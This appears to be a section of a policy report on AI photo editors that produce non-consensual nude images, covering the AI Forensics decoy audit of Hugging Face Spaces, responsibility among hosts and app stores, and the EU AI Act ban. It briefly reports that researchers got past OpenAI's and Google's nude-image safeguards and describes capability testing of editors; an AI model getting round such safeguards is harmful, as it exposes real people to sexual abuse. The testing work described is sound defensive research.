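News reports have misstated the resulting percentages. The 83% in Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* is the share of sexual requests that sought to undress someone or sexualize them in other ways, but the article presents it as the share of all requests that sought to undress someone. The next table converts the figures into shares of all requests the decoys received.

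| Kind of request | As AI Forensics reports it | Share of all requests | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 73% | 789 |
| Undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture | 83% of sexual requests | 61% | 655 |
| The same, where that person is a woman | 95% of those | 58% | 622 |
| Sexual and aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 4.9% | 53 |

In a later note, AI Forensics reports that "up to 4.5%" of all requests targeted children, without explaining why this differs from the earlier figure. Either figure means that editors nobody had advertised received about 50 such requests in one week.

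Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests, which fits the finding from 4chan that most targets are no longer celebrities. But the researchers couldn't tell how many of the unknown people were real rather than AI-generated, and a picture of an invented woman is not NCII. They checked part of the sorting by hand but give no error rate.

### Does the decoy's traffic resemble an ordinary editor's?

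AI Forensics calls its 73% figure a lower bound because its decoys were not advertised as sexual. This is a fair inference for other editing Spaces on Hugging Face, but applying the figure to a phone's photo app would be a mistake.

A site for AI developers attracts different visitors from mainstream products. Someone who wants to brighten a holiday photo already has a free tool on their phone and has little reason to look for an editor there, while someone ChatGPT has just refused does. If abusive users go looking for other tools when mainstream products turn them away, part of the 73% results from the mainstream filters.

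The error message probably distorted the count too. Someone who wants a nude may be more likely to keep rewording a failed request than someone who wants a background removed. AI Forensics deleted duplicates, but this would not remove reworded requests. For good privacy reasons, it also chose not to record identifying information, so nobody knows how many people sent the 1,081 requests.

This can be put in numbers. Let s be the share of visitors who want a sexual edit, and suppose that each of them sends k times as many requests as other visitors do. The share of requests that are sexual is then

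sk / (sk + 1 − s)

If 73% of requests are for sexual edits and all visitors send the same number of requests, then 73% of visitors want sexual edits. If those visitors each send five times as many requests as the others, their share is about 35%. If they send ten times as many, it is about 21%, which would still be shockingly high for a photo app.

The number may not be peculiar to Hugging Face, because X is a mainstream network and about 65% of the Grok pictures that the Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled there in January were sexualized. The requests came after users found out that Grok would comply. The base rate seems to depend on what people expect an editor to do, as well as on who they are. If so, a filter that works also lowers the share of abusive requests over time, and a host that leaves its editors unfiltered will attract more of them.

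The practical conclusion for the Spaces doesn't depend on the exact share. Once the base rate passes a few per cent, most of a filter's blocks are correct, and no plausible correction lowers the rate in the decoys' traffic that far.

Publishing the audit risked showing more people where to find undressing tools, a dual-use problem like that of the bird flu papers, which risked showing how to make a virus spread. AI Forensics judged that users were already finding the tools in large numbers and that not publishing would do more harm. It also told Hugging Face before publication so that the company could act first.

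### "Not technically possible"

According to Europa Press' *Hugging Face apenas frena los 'deepfakes' que desnudan a mujeres y menores* (2026), AI Forensics wants a central filter on all inputs to and outputs from Hugging Face Spaces, so that protection doesn't depend on each developer. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, told the press that most developers prefer not to add safeguards.

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the issue. It also reportedly maintained that it is not technically possible to check every request and finished picture on the site. Both statements appear in a letter that Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, sent to the company's chief executive on 30 July.

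The company's second statement has some merit. A Space can contain any code its author likes, and some Spaces send the picture to another company's servers. Hugging Face has no single point where it could intercept every image.

Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, replied on behalf of AI Forensics in August. They looked at the 55 most "trending" image-editing Spaces and found that 83% used Gradio, a free toolkit for building AI demos. Almost any app built with Gradio also accepts requests from other programs. So they wrote a program that sends test requests to Spaces, and it found several that could undress whoever was in the picture. Their check combines two measurements:

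1. Is the face in the output similar enough to the face in the uploaded photo to be the same person?
2. Does the output contain sexual content?

A picture that contains nudity but doesn't match the uploaded face may be legal adult material showing nobody real. If the face also matches, the Space has sexualized the person in the upload. Requiring both targets the right harm and is a better definition than nudity alone, but it has limits, which Bouchaud and Faddoul admit. Somebody has to choose how similar two faces must be, and nudity detectors miss sexualized pictures in which the woman stays dressed, which some users had asked the decoys for. Comparing faces also can't help when the user names a celebrity instead of uploading a photo, though Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest adding a recognition step for that.

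Hugging Face and AI Forensics are partly talking about different things. Filtering every request on every Space may well be impractical. Testing each editing Space with an artificial photo is much less work and doesn't require inspecting what users upload. The US government plans to test DNA suppliers in a similar way, using mock orders. The host would have to repeat the test from time to time, since a developer can change a Space after it passes.

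Hugging Face is also better placed to act than its reply suggests, because it has owned Gradio since 2021. It could build an output check into the toolkit and leave it on by default. Developers could still remove it, but many who add no safeguards have probably never thought about them, and a default would require no work from them.

If a Space fails the test, Hugging Face should require a filter as a condition of running the model on its site, rather than remove the Space. Seven of nine leading models failed, and these are general editors that can also make legitimate edits, such as adding a grandmother to a wedding photo. The filter would not cover people who download the model, which is a gap, but they are fewer and need more skill.

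### Who answers for a hosted editor

TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) notes that the platform, the model's publisher, the app's developer and the computing provider may all be different parties. When an ex-partner makes a fake nude on a Hugging Face Space, each of the four can say another is responsible. The article adds, correctly, that the tests don't show every model on Hugging Face to be unsafe and that Hugging Face did not develop all the tools involved.

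Each party can do something that the others can't.

| Party | What it can do | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the model | Filter the training data, erase concepts | Copies that others have fine-tuned |
| Developer of the app | Add checks on uploads and outputs | Other apps that use the same model |
| Host | Test apps, require filters, remove models and accounts | Models that people run at home |
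| Supplier of computing power | Refuse to produce certain pictures | Customers who move to another supplier |
| Payment company | Stop a service from charging | Free tools |

In December 2023 OctoML, the computing supplier that ran the image generator on Civitai's website, added its own filter after a 404 Media investigation exposed abusive use, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. When the journalists then requested a nude woman, the generator refused and showed a message asking whether the refusal was a mistake. The case shows that someone other than the model's maker can install a filter. It helps less with Hugging Face's objection, because OctoML produced the pictures itself and so had one place to put the filter. The filter was also blunt, since a nude of nobody in particular harms no identifiable person.

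In her letter, Hassan asked Hugging Face what review a Space went through before the public could use it, how many Spaces the company had found capable of producing NCII, and how many it had removed. She asked whether the company had ever tried filtering and what specifically had prevented it. She also asked which safeguards were the responsibility of Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside supplier. The deadline for a reply was 20 August.

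The question of hers that matters most to victims is how a person can tell Hugging Face that someone used one of its tools to make an intimate picture of them. A complaints page for reporting a model works only if the complainant knows which model was used, and the colleague in request 4 has at most the picture.

Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's High Commissioner for Childhood, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police service that handles reports of illegal online content, and the media regulator Arcom. The EU ban that began to apply on 2 December requires reasonable safeguards, which makes it more pressing to settle which party must provide them.

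Whoever is responsible, a lack of money should not prevent safeguards. On 3 September, the chip maker Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and keep it an open platform (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*).

The best argument against holding hosts responsible is that Hugging Face is closer to a library than to a publisher. Researchers depend on it, and a host that feared liability for every file might remove useful models at the first complaint. This argument is good for stored files but much weaker for Spaces, where Hugging Face's own computers often generate the image. OpenAI and Google also run image editors for the public, and people expect them to have filters.

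### App stores

Apple and Google are in a similar position for phones. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* describes undressing services that reach customers through both companies' platforms and through Meta, Telegram and X. The services sell monthly subscriptions or virtual coins, and more and more can turn one photo of a real person into a short explicit video.

Google Play and Apple's App Store have had rules that cover undressing apps for years. Google Play bans apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing, even if the developer calls the app a prank. Apple's guidelines bar overtly sexual or pornographic material. Google's rule depends on what an app claims to do, so an app that calls itself a photo editor can run an unfiltered open-weight model without breaking it.

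Apple and Google could close much of this gap with the test that AI Forensics used. Both already review apps before listing them. A reviewer could upload a photo of an artificial person, ask in plain words for the clothes to be removed, and reject the app if it complies. As with Spaces, the stores would have to repeat the test, because the model usually runs on the developer's servers and can change soon after the app is approved.

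In October 2026 a study tested how well Apple's and Google's app stores protect younger users. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Nudify' Apps Downloaded by Accounts Posing as 13-Year-Olds Despite Safeguards* (2026) reports that accounts registered to 13-year-olds could get undressing apps from both stores despite parental controls. It adds that young users remain exposed through the apps' age ratings and through downloads that persist.

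Children are victims of these apps as well as users. Over 18 months, eSafety received twice as many reports as before from people under 18 about digitally altered images, according to SBS, and four in five concerned women or girls. Keeping the apps off teenagers' phones would presumably prevent some of the pictures that pupils make of their classmates.

Even a correct age rating is the wrong remedy for an undressing app. Age ratings are meant to keep children away from products that are fine for adults, such as violent games. They protect the app's user, not the person in the photo who is harmed. If Apple and Google rated every such app 18+ and enforced the rating perfectly, an adult could still download one and make a fake nude of a colleague.

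## The EU ban on intimate images made without consent

The EU regulates these tools mainly through the companies that make and run them. Since 2 December 2026, its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has banned AI systems that produce intimate pictures of real people without their consent, depending on the systems' purpose and safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the Act, which lists AI practices prohibited in the EU. The ban combines capability-based, consent-based and intent-based control, and it gives a sensible answer to five of the six requests, but it does not cover the request for a picture of a colleague in a bikini.

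### How the ban came about

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, aimed to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its requirements, and it did not include the ban. Grok then generated large numbers of sexualized pictures of real people on X, and Euronews (2026) blamed X for making such tools extremely easy to access. By March 2026, both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, had added a ban to their negotiating positions.

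Parliament wanted to ban systems that make intimate or sexually explicit pictures resembling an identifiable real person without that person's consent, except systems with effective safety measures. The Council's version also covered child sexual abuse material. The final law bans both kinds of material. It still protects companies with good safeguards, but the safeguards must be "reasonable and adequate", a standard that depends more on what can fairly be expected of the company and less on the result.

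Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, told colleagues before the vote that the law targeted systems "designed to strip clothes from photographs of real people", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*. The final text also covers systems not designed for undressing people, so it matters to general photo editors.

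### Which pictures the ban covers

Article 5(1)(ba) covers realistic images, videos, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or shows that person in sexually explicit activities. The law's recitals, numbered paragraphs that come before the articles, explain how to read them. Recital 12 lists the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae as intimate parts.

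"Realistic" describes the person, not the scene, so a believable nude of a minister standing on the moon counts, even if the body looks nothing like hers. The ban doesn't cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, invented people, or partial nudity that hides the intimate parts.

That last exclusion leaves most swimwear images outside the ban. In the simplified exposure score used earlier for nudity filters, it is equivalent to giving the listed body parts a weight of one and everything else a weight of zero. An edit that puts someone in an ordinary bikini scores zero, however humiliating the picture, as does one that gives them a sexualized pose in office clothes or removes their hijab. A very skimpy bikini might count because it can expose the buttocks or much of the breasts, but the recital doesn't specify how much skin makes a breast "exposed".

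Much of the January abuse on X therefore falls outside the ban it prompted, because Grok usually refused to produce nudity and instead put people in revealing clothes. Tech Policy Press noted that AI images of the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni in lingerie had brought the subject back into the news shortly before the June vote. The ban would not cover a system that made those images unless they showed one of the listed body parts uncovered.

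The omission was deliberate, because the recital protects partial nudity and names virtual try-on tools as a lawful use. A ban on every revealing picture would have applied to the shopper too, and a fine of up to €35 million is a heavy penalty for something that depends on a judgement about swimwear. The drawback is that the colleague has to rely on company rules such as X's or on her own country's law.

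A separate ban on child sexual abuse material, Article 5(1)(bb), has no consent condition. The only exceptions are cases where national law gives a defence, such as police work or testing whether a system complies.

### What counts as consent

The pictured person's consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must concern the particular edit. EU data protection law uses nearly the same words, so courts already have years of cases to draw on. Applied to photo editing, the terms rule out a good deal:

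- An employee whose manager asks for permission may not be free to refuse.
- A woman who agreed to a headshot has not agreed to a nude.
- Someone who doesn't know that an AI system will produce the picture, or what it will show, is not informed.
- Posting a holiday photo in public or failing to change a privacy setting is not explicit agreement to anything.

An opt-out like X's toggle or Meta's withdrawn tagging feature could not meet this standard for intimate images. Sora's register of faces comes closer, but a standing permission for all mutual followers would hardly be specific enough for a nude image.

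Under Recital 12, systems intended for such pictures should come with means for "reliable collection and demonstration of consent of the depicted person". A checkbox records only the uploader's claim that the person consented. To meet the recital, a service would need evidence from that person directly, such as the live selfie and approval of a single edit described earlier.

Medical tools may show intimate parts with the patient's consent. In exceptional cases, the recital also allows their use for diagnosis and treatment when a patient cannot consent, such as in an emergency.

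### When a provider breaks the ban

The AI Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system and offers it under their own name. Article 5(1a) bans putting a system on the EU market in either of two situations.

A system can fall under the ban because its intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. The AI Act already defines intended purpose by what the provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents, so an app that promises to undress anyone in a photo meets this test. Like the Biological Weapons Convention's purpose test, it works well only against people who admit their aim. An undressing app could state that it is only for pictures of consenting adults. The most natural reading of recital 12 is that such an app is lawful only if it actually collects the pictured person's consent, but the article itself doesn't spell this out.

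The other situation concerns general editors, and three things must be true of the system together:

1. Its design, training, capabilities or features make the forbidden pictures a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
2. Users can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
3. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about.

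The provider's motives don't matter under this test. It is a capability-based control because it starts from what the system can do, but it exempts capable systems that have good safeguards. The test could hardly work without that exception, because any editor that can remove a coat can probably remove a shirt. Recital 12 confirms that the ban should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical ability.

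The Hugging Face models that undressed a woman when AI Forensics asked in one plain sentence are probably an easy case under the ban. The result is foreseeable and reproducible and requires no technical modification, and the provider of an app that runs such a model without a filter has little basis for claiming adequate safeguards.

The recital gives examples of how providers can comply: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and generated images, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. No single measure is compulsory. Companies that keep control of a system, for example by offering it through a website, may also have to follow up cases of misuse. OpenAI's four checks are among the kinds of measures listed, though the list doesn't show how well any measure works.

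### When a user breaks the ban

A "deployer" in the AI Act is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. For deployers, the ban depends on intent, and they break it only by using a system *for the purpose* of making the forbidden material. A designer who asks for a beach poster and gets an accidental nude has not broken the ban, and neither has someone who makes ordinary edits with a system that lacks proper safeguards. Someone who gets around the safeguards of a lawful editor to make a nude of a colleague has broken it.

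The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system in a personal, non-professional activity. An ex-partner who makes a fake nude at home for his own use is probably not a deployer, so the ban on use probably doesn't apply to him. The ban is much easier to apply to a blackmailer who makes such pictures for money.

Criminal law has to fill the gap, and recital 15 allows it to. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise fabricated sexually explicit images of real people by June 2027, but only where the creator then makes them public and serious harm is likely. Until an image is made public, protection for the woman it shows depends on national law and, above all, on whether the editing tool refused to make it.

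### Edits that add no exposure

Article 5(1b) excludes edits that neither increase the exposure of any intimate part already in the picture nor change the nature of the sexual activity it shows. Examples in Recital 12 include changing the background, adding a text heading, and increasing contrast or brightness.

The ban applies to the change an edit makes, a rule that was missing from X's announcement in January. A family can have a stranger removed from a photo taken on a nudist beach, even though the finished picture still shows nudity. A woman can have a leaked picture of herself blurred, and a news organisation can cover a victim's body before publishing a picture. EU law allows services to make these edits, so any service that refuses them does so by choice.

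The exception also covers some harmful edits. Someone who sharpens a leaked nude before passing it on makes the abuse worse without exposing anything new. Yang and colleagues found neutral edits to unsafe pictures hard to classify for the same reason. EU law allows the edit and leaves the distribution to other laws. The ban does apply to removing a blur that someone added to protect the victim, because that increases exposure.

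Request 5 shows a weakness in the wording. If the user uploads an existing nude photo of a stranger and asks for the ex-partner's face on it, the body is as naked after the edit as before. On a literal reading, the exposure of "any depicted intimate parts" has not increased, so a defence lawyer could argue that the face swap is exempt.

The argument should fail. The exception covers only manipulating material, while the ban also covers generating it. More importantly, the ban protects an identifiable person, and the picture showed nothing of the ex-partner before the edit. Under Recital 12, a depiction can be realistic without matching her real appearance, so it doesn't help the argument that the body belongs to someone else. Still, Article 5(1b) could have removed the doubt by specifying that exposure means exposure of the person who appears in the result.

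### The six requests under the ban

The table assumes that the system is available in the EU and that the request goes to the provider of a general editor, not of a dedicated undressing app.

| Request | Sensible answer | Does the ban cover the picture? | Doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Grandmother at the wedding | Allow | No | None, since she is clothed |
| 2. Stranger on the beach | Allow | No | None, even on a nudist beach |
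| 3. User in a bikini | Allow | No | None, since she agrees and an ordinary bikini hides the listed parts |
| 4. Colleague in a bikini | Refuse | Probably not | A very revealing bikini might count |
| 5. Ex-partner's face on a nude body | Refuse | Almost certainly yes | Whether a private user is liable as well as the provider |
| 6. Blurring a leaked picture | Allow | No | None, because the edit reduces exposure |

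Each of the three crude rules at the start of this report failed on at least one request that the ban handles well. The ban looks at what an edit adds, which avoids the capability rule's mistake about the beach, and requires permission only for intimate pictures, which avoids the consent rule's mistake about the grandmother. The drawback is that the ban does not distinguish request 4 from request 3.

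Nothing in Regulation 2026/1744 prevents a company from refusing more than the ban requires. A service that wants to protect the colleague can adopt its own swimwear rule or ask for her permission.

### What can "reliably prevent" mean?

In October 2026, Kern (2026) reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* that researchers had got past OpenAI's and Google's safeguards against nude images, and that newer models were said to be even more susceptible. If "reliably prevent" meant that no determined person ever got past the safeguards, the ban would probably forbid every capable image model on the EU market.

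Recital 12 points to a lower standard, under which safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the banned images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, but not attempts that involve significant technical modification. If someone does get around them, the provider must make reasonable corrections.

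Comparing a company with the state of the art can show whether it lags behind. In EditSafetyBench, Gemini blocked most openly harmful instructions, while Alibaba's online service blocked very few. Those results are for older systems and cover many kinds of harm besides nudity, but a similar gap for sexual edits would be hard to defend. The comparison doesn't help if the whole industry does badly. If the same simple trick worked on every leading model, they would all match the state of the art, and a regulator would have to rely on the words "sufficiently reduce".

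A regulator could turn those words into a maximum failure rate with the formula for repeated attempts used earlier for erased models. For someone who makes 20 attempts to have less than a 5% chance of getting even one forbidden picture, each attempt could have at most about a 0.26% chance of success. When a system fails none of N tests, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is roughly 3/N, so a provider would need about 1,200 tests in a row without a failure to show that its system meets that limit. Even a perfect score on the roughly 193 sexual prompts in OpenAI's test would only rule out failure rates above about 1.6%.

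The figures of 20 attempts and 5% are arbitrary, and the formula treats attempts as independent, although people learn from each refusal. A regulator would also need tests with varied wording and photos. But a word like "reliably" needs some such figure to mean the same thing across member states, and neither the article nor the recital contains one.

The European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on how the bans work, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The final version would be a good place for a test protocol. Guidelines do not bind courts, but they usually influence what authorities look for first.

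### Objections to the ban

The safeguard standard is vague, and a company that misinterprets it risks an enormous fine. A precise list of required filters would be easier to follow, but it would become outdated quickly, as the US government's list of 15 dangerous agents did, and a company could install every filter on it and still have an editor that undresses people in photos. A general standard with published test methods would be fairer to companies than either the current standard or a list, but companies currently have only the general standard.

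Vagueness also pushes companies toward over-refusal. The inequality used for DNA orders weighs the harm of an abusive request against the benefit of a legitimate one. The ban raises the harm for the company, which may now be fined for a nude its filter misses. It leaves the benefit unchanged, because no EU rule penalises a company for refusing to blur a leaked picture or edit a beach photo. A cautious legal department will therefore want a stricter filter than the law requires. Guidelines could counter this by stating that regulators will also look at wrongful refusals, or at least by listing edits that carry no legal risk.

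Lawmakers also moved fast. The EU's two data protection bodies issued their joint opinion on the omnibus on 20 January 2026, about two months before Parliament and the Council settled on their versions of the ban, so the proposal they reviewed did not include it. The law entered into force on 27 July, and the ban applied a little over four months later. Companies got draft guidelines only once the ban had begun, and the final version is still to come.

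This haste probably caused some of the loose wording, including the face-swap problem in Article 5(1b). But at a normal legislative pace, undressing apps would have stayed legal for perhaps another two or three years, and the AI Act requires the Commission to keep Article 5 under review. Speed was defensible for a rule about a harm this well documented. The omission of bikinis was deliberate rather than a result of haste, and it will matter more to most victims than any drafting slip.

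The objection from open-source developers is the hardest to answer. In *Addition to the AI Act*, an April policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban but warned of side effects for open-source AI. They also wanted lawmakers to spare legitimate uses and to limit liability to systems without adequate safeguards. The final text includes the limit on liability, but this doesn't fully address the warning about open source, because people who publish an open-weight model cannot guarantee that a safeguard will stay in place after the download.

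If a developer releases an editing model with a filter that users can leave out in a moment, leaving it out is hard to call a "significant technical modification", and the forbidden outcome is foreseeable and reproducible. Fine-tuning a model to restore an ability that the developer had removed by excluding material from the training data looks more like a significant modification. On this reading, the law favors limits built into the model over separate filters, although filters are more accurate for ordinary users.

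Developers have two defences. First, the AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems, and a file of model parameters may not count as a system until someone builds an app around it. Second, under Recital 12, authorities should consider how a provider releases its system, including as open source, when they decide what corrections are reasonable. The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't help, because it doesn't cover the practices banned by Article 5.

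The most workable division would make the app's operator responsible for its filters and expect the model's publisher to do what is possible before release. Shultz and colleagues recommend broader rules that cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which place a link to an undressing tool beside a politician's portrait. They would also require hosts, payment companies and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

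### Enforcement, and the first day

National authorities and the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, share enforcement. The AI Office handles AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, along with AI tools built into the largest online platforms. It would probably handle ChatGPT's image editor and Grok on X, while a national authority would handle a small undressing site. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the office oversees, the office has four months to say whether it will. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

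Under the AI Act, fines for large companies can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so an undressing site with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. The lower limit makes sense for a start-up that misjudged a filter, but it also benefits a business that sells only the banned product. For such a business, an order to leave the market matters much more than the fine.

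The early evidence is discouraging. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Most seemed to rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings that ask users to confirm they have consent.

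Mantzarlis and a colleague also uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated image of a woman to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Because the woman did not exist, none of these pictures broke the ban, and a site could claim that it would have treated a real woman differently. This claim is hard to believe from services that advertise undressing uploaded photos, but a regulator needs evidence that it is false.

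Mantzarlis suggests letting regulators see in full how the sites process uploads, or protecting testers who use real photos donated for the purpose. Donated photos would solve the legal problem, because the volunteer has agreed to the test and making the picture harms and wrongs nobody. Somebody else would upload her photo, and if the site produced a nude without contacting her, the test would show that the site doesn't check whether the pictured person agreed. Testers would have to store the results carefully, and an explicit legal protection for them would still be wise, because the recitals' passage on testing concerns child abuse material.

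Many of these sites operate from outside the EU, where an authority may struggle to collect a fine, but they depend on firms within easier reach. Mantzarlis found that the sites still used services from companies such as Cloudflare and Google, that at least two sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, and that the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta. The European Commission addressed this part of the problem under a different law, the Digital Services Act. On 2 December it sent information requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they keep undressing apps from spreading through their services.

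### The United States and the United Kingdom

American federal law focuses on publication. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a convincing AI-generated fake. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz and colleagues point out that the UK now has a 48-hour rule too, while none of the EU laws they examined, including the omnibus, sets a fixed deadline. The American act does not ban making the image or offering the tool, although some states, including Minnesota, go further. So a woman whose ex-partner posts a fake nude has a faster remedy in the United States than in the EU, but federal law gives her little protection before he posts it.

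In England and Wales, the ex-partner commits a crime by making the picture, even if he never shows it to anyone. Since February 2026 it has been an offence to intentionally create a fabricated intimate image of an adult, or to ask someone else to create one, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief in it. English law also counts pictures in underwear as intimate, so the offence covers fake lingerie pictures that the EU ban leaves out, though whether it covers bikini pictures is arguable. UK lawmakers have also created an offence of supplying undressing tools. Mai and colleagues explained that this offence depends on the intent behind the tool, which makes it narrower than the EU's provider test. Prosecutors could use it against an app built for undressing people, but not against a general editor with careless safeguards.
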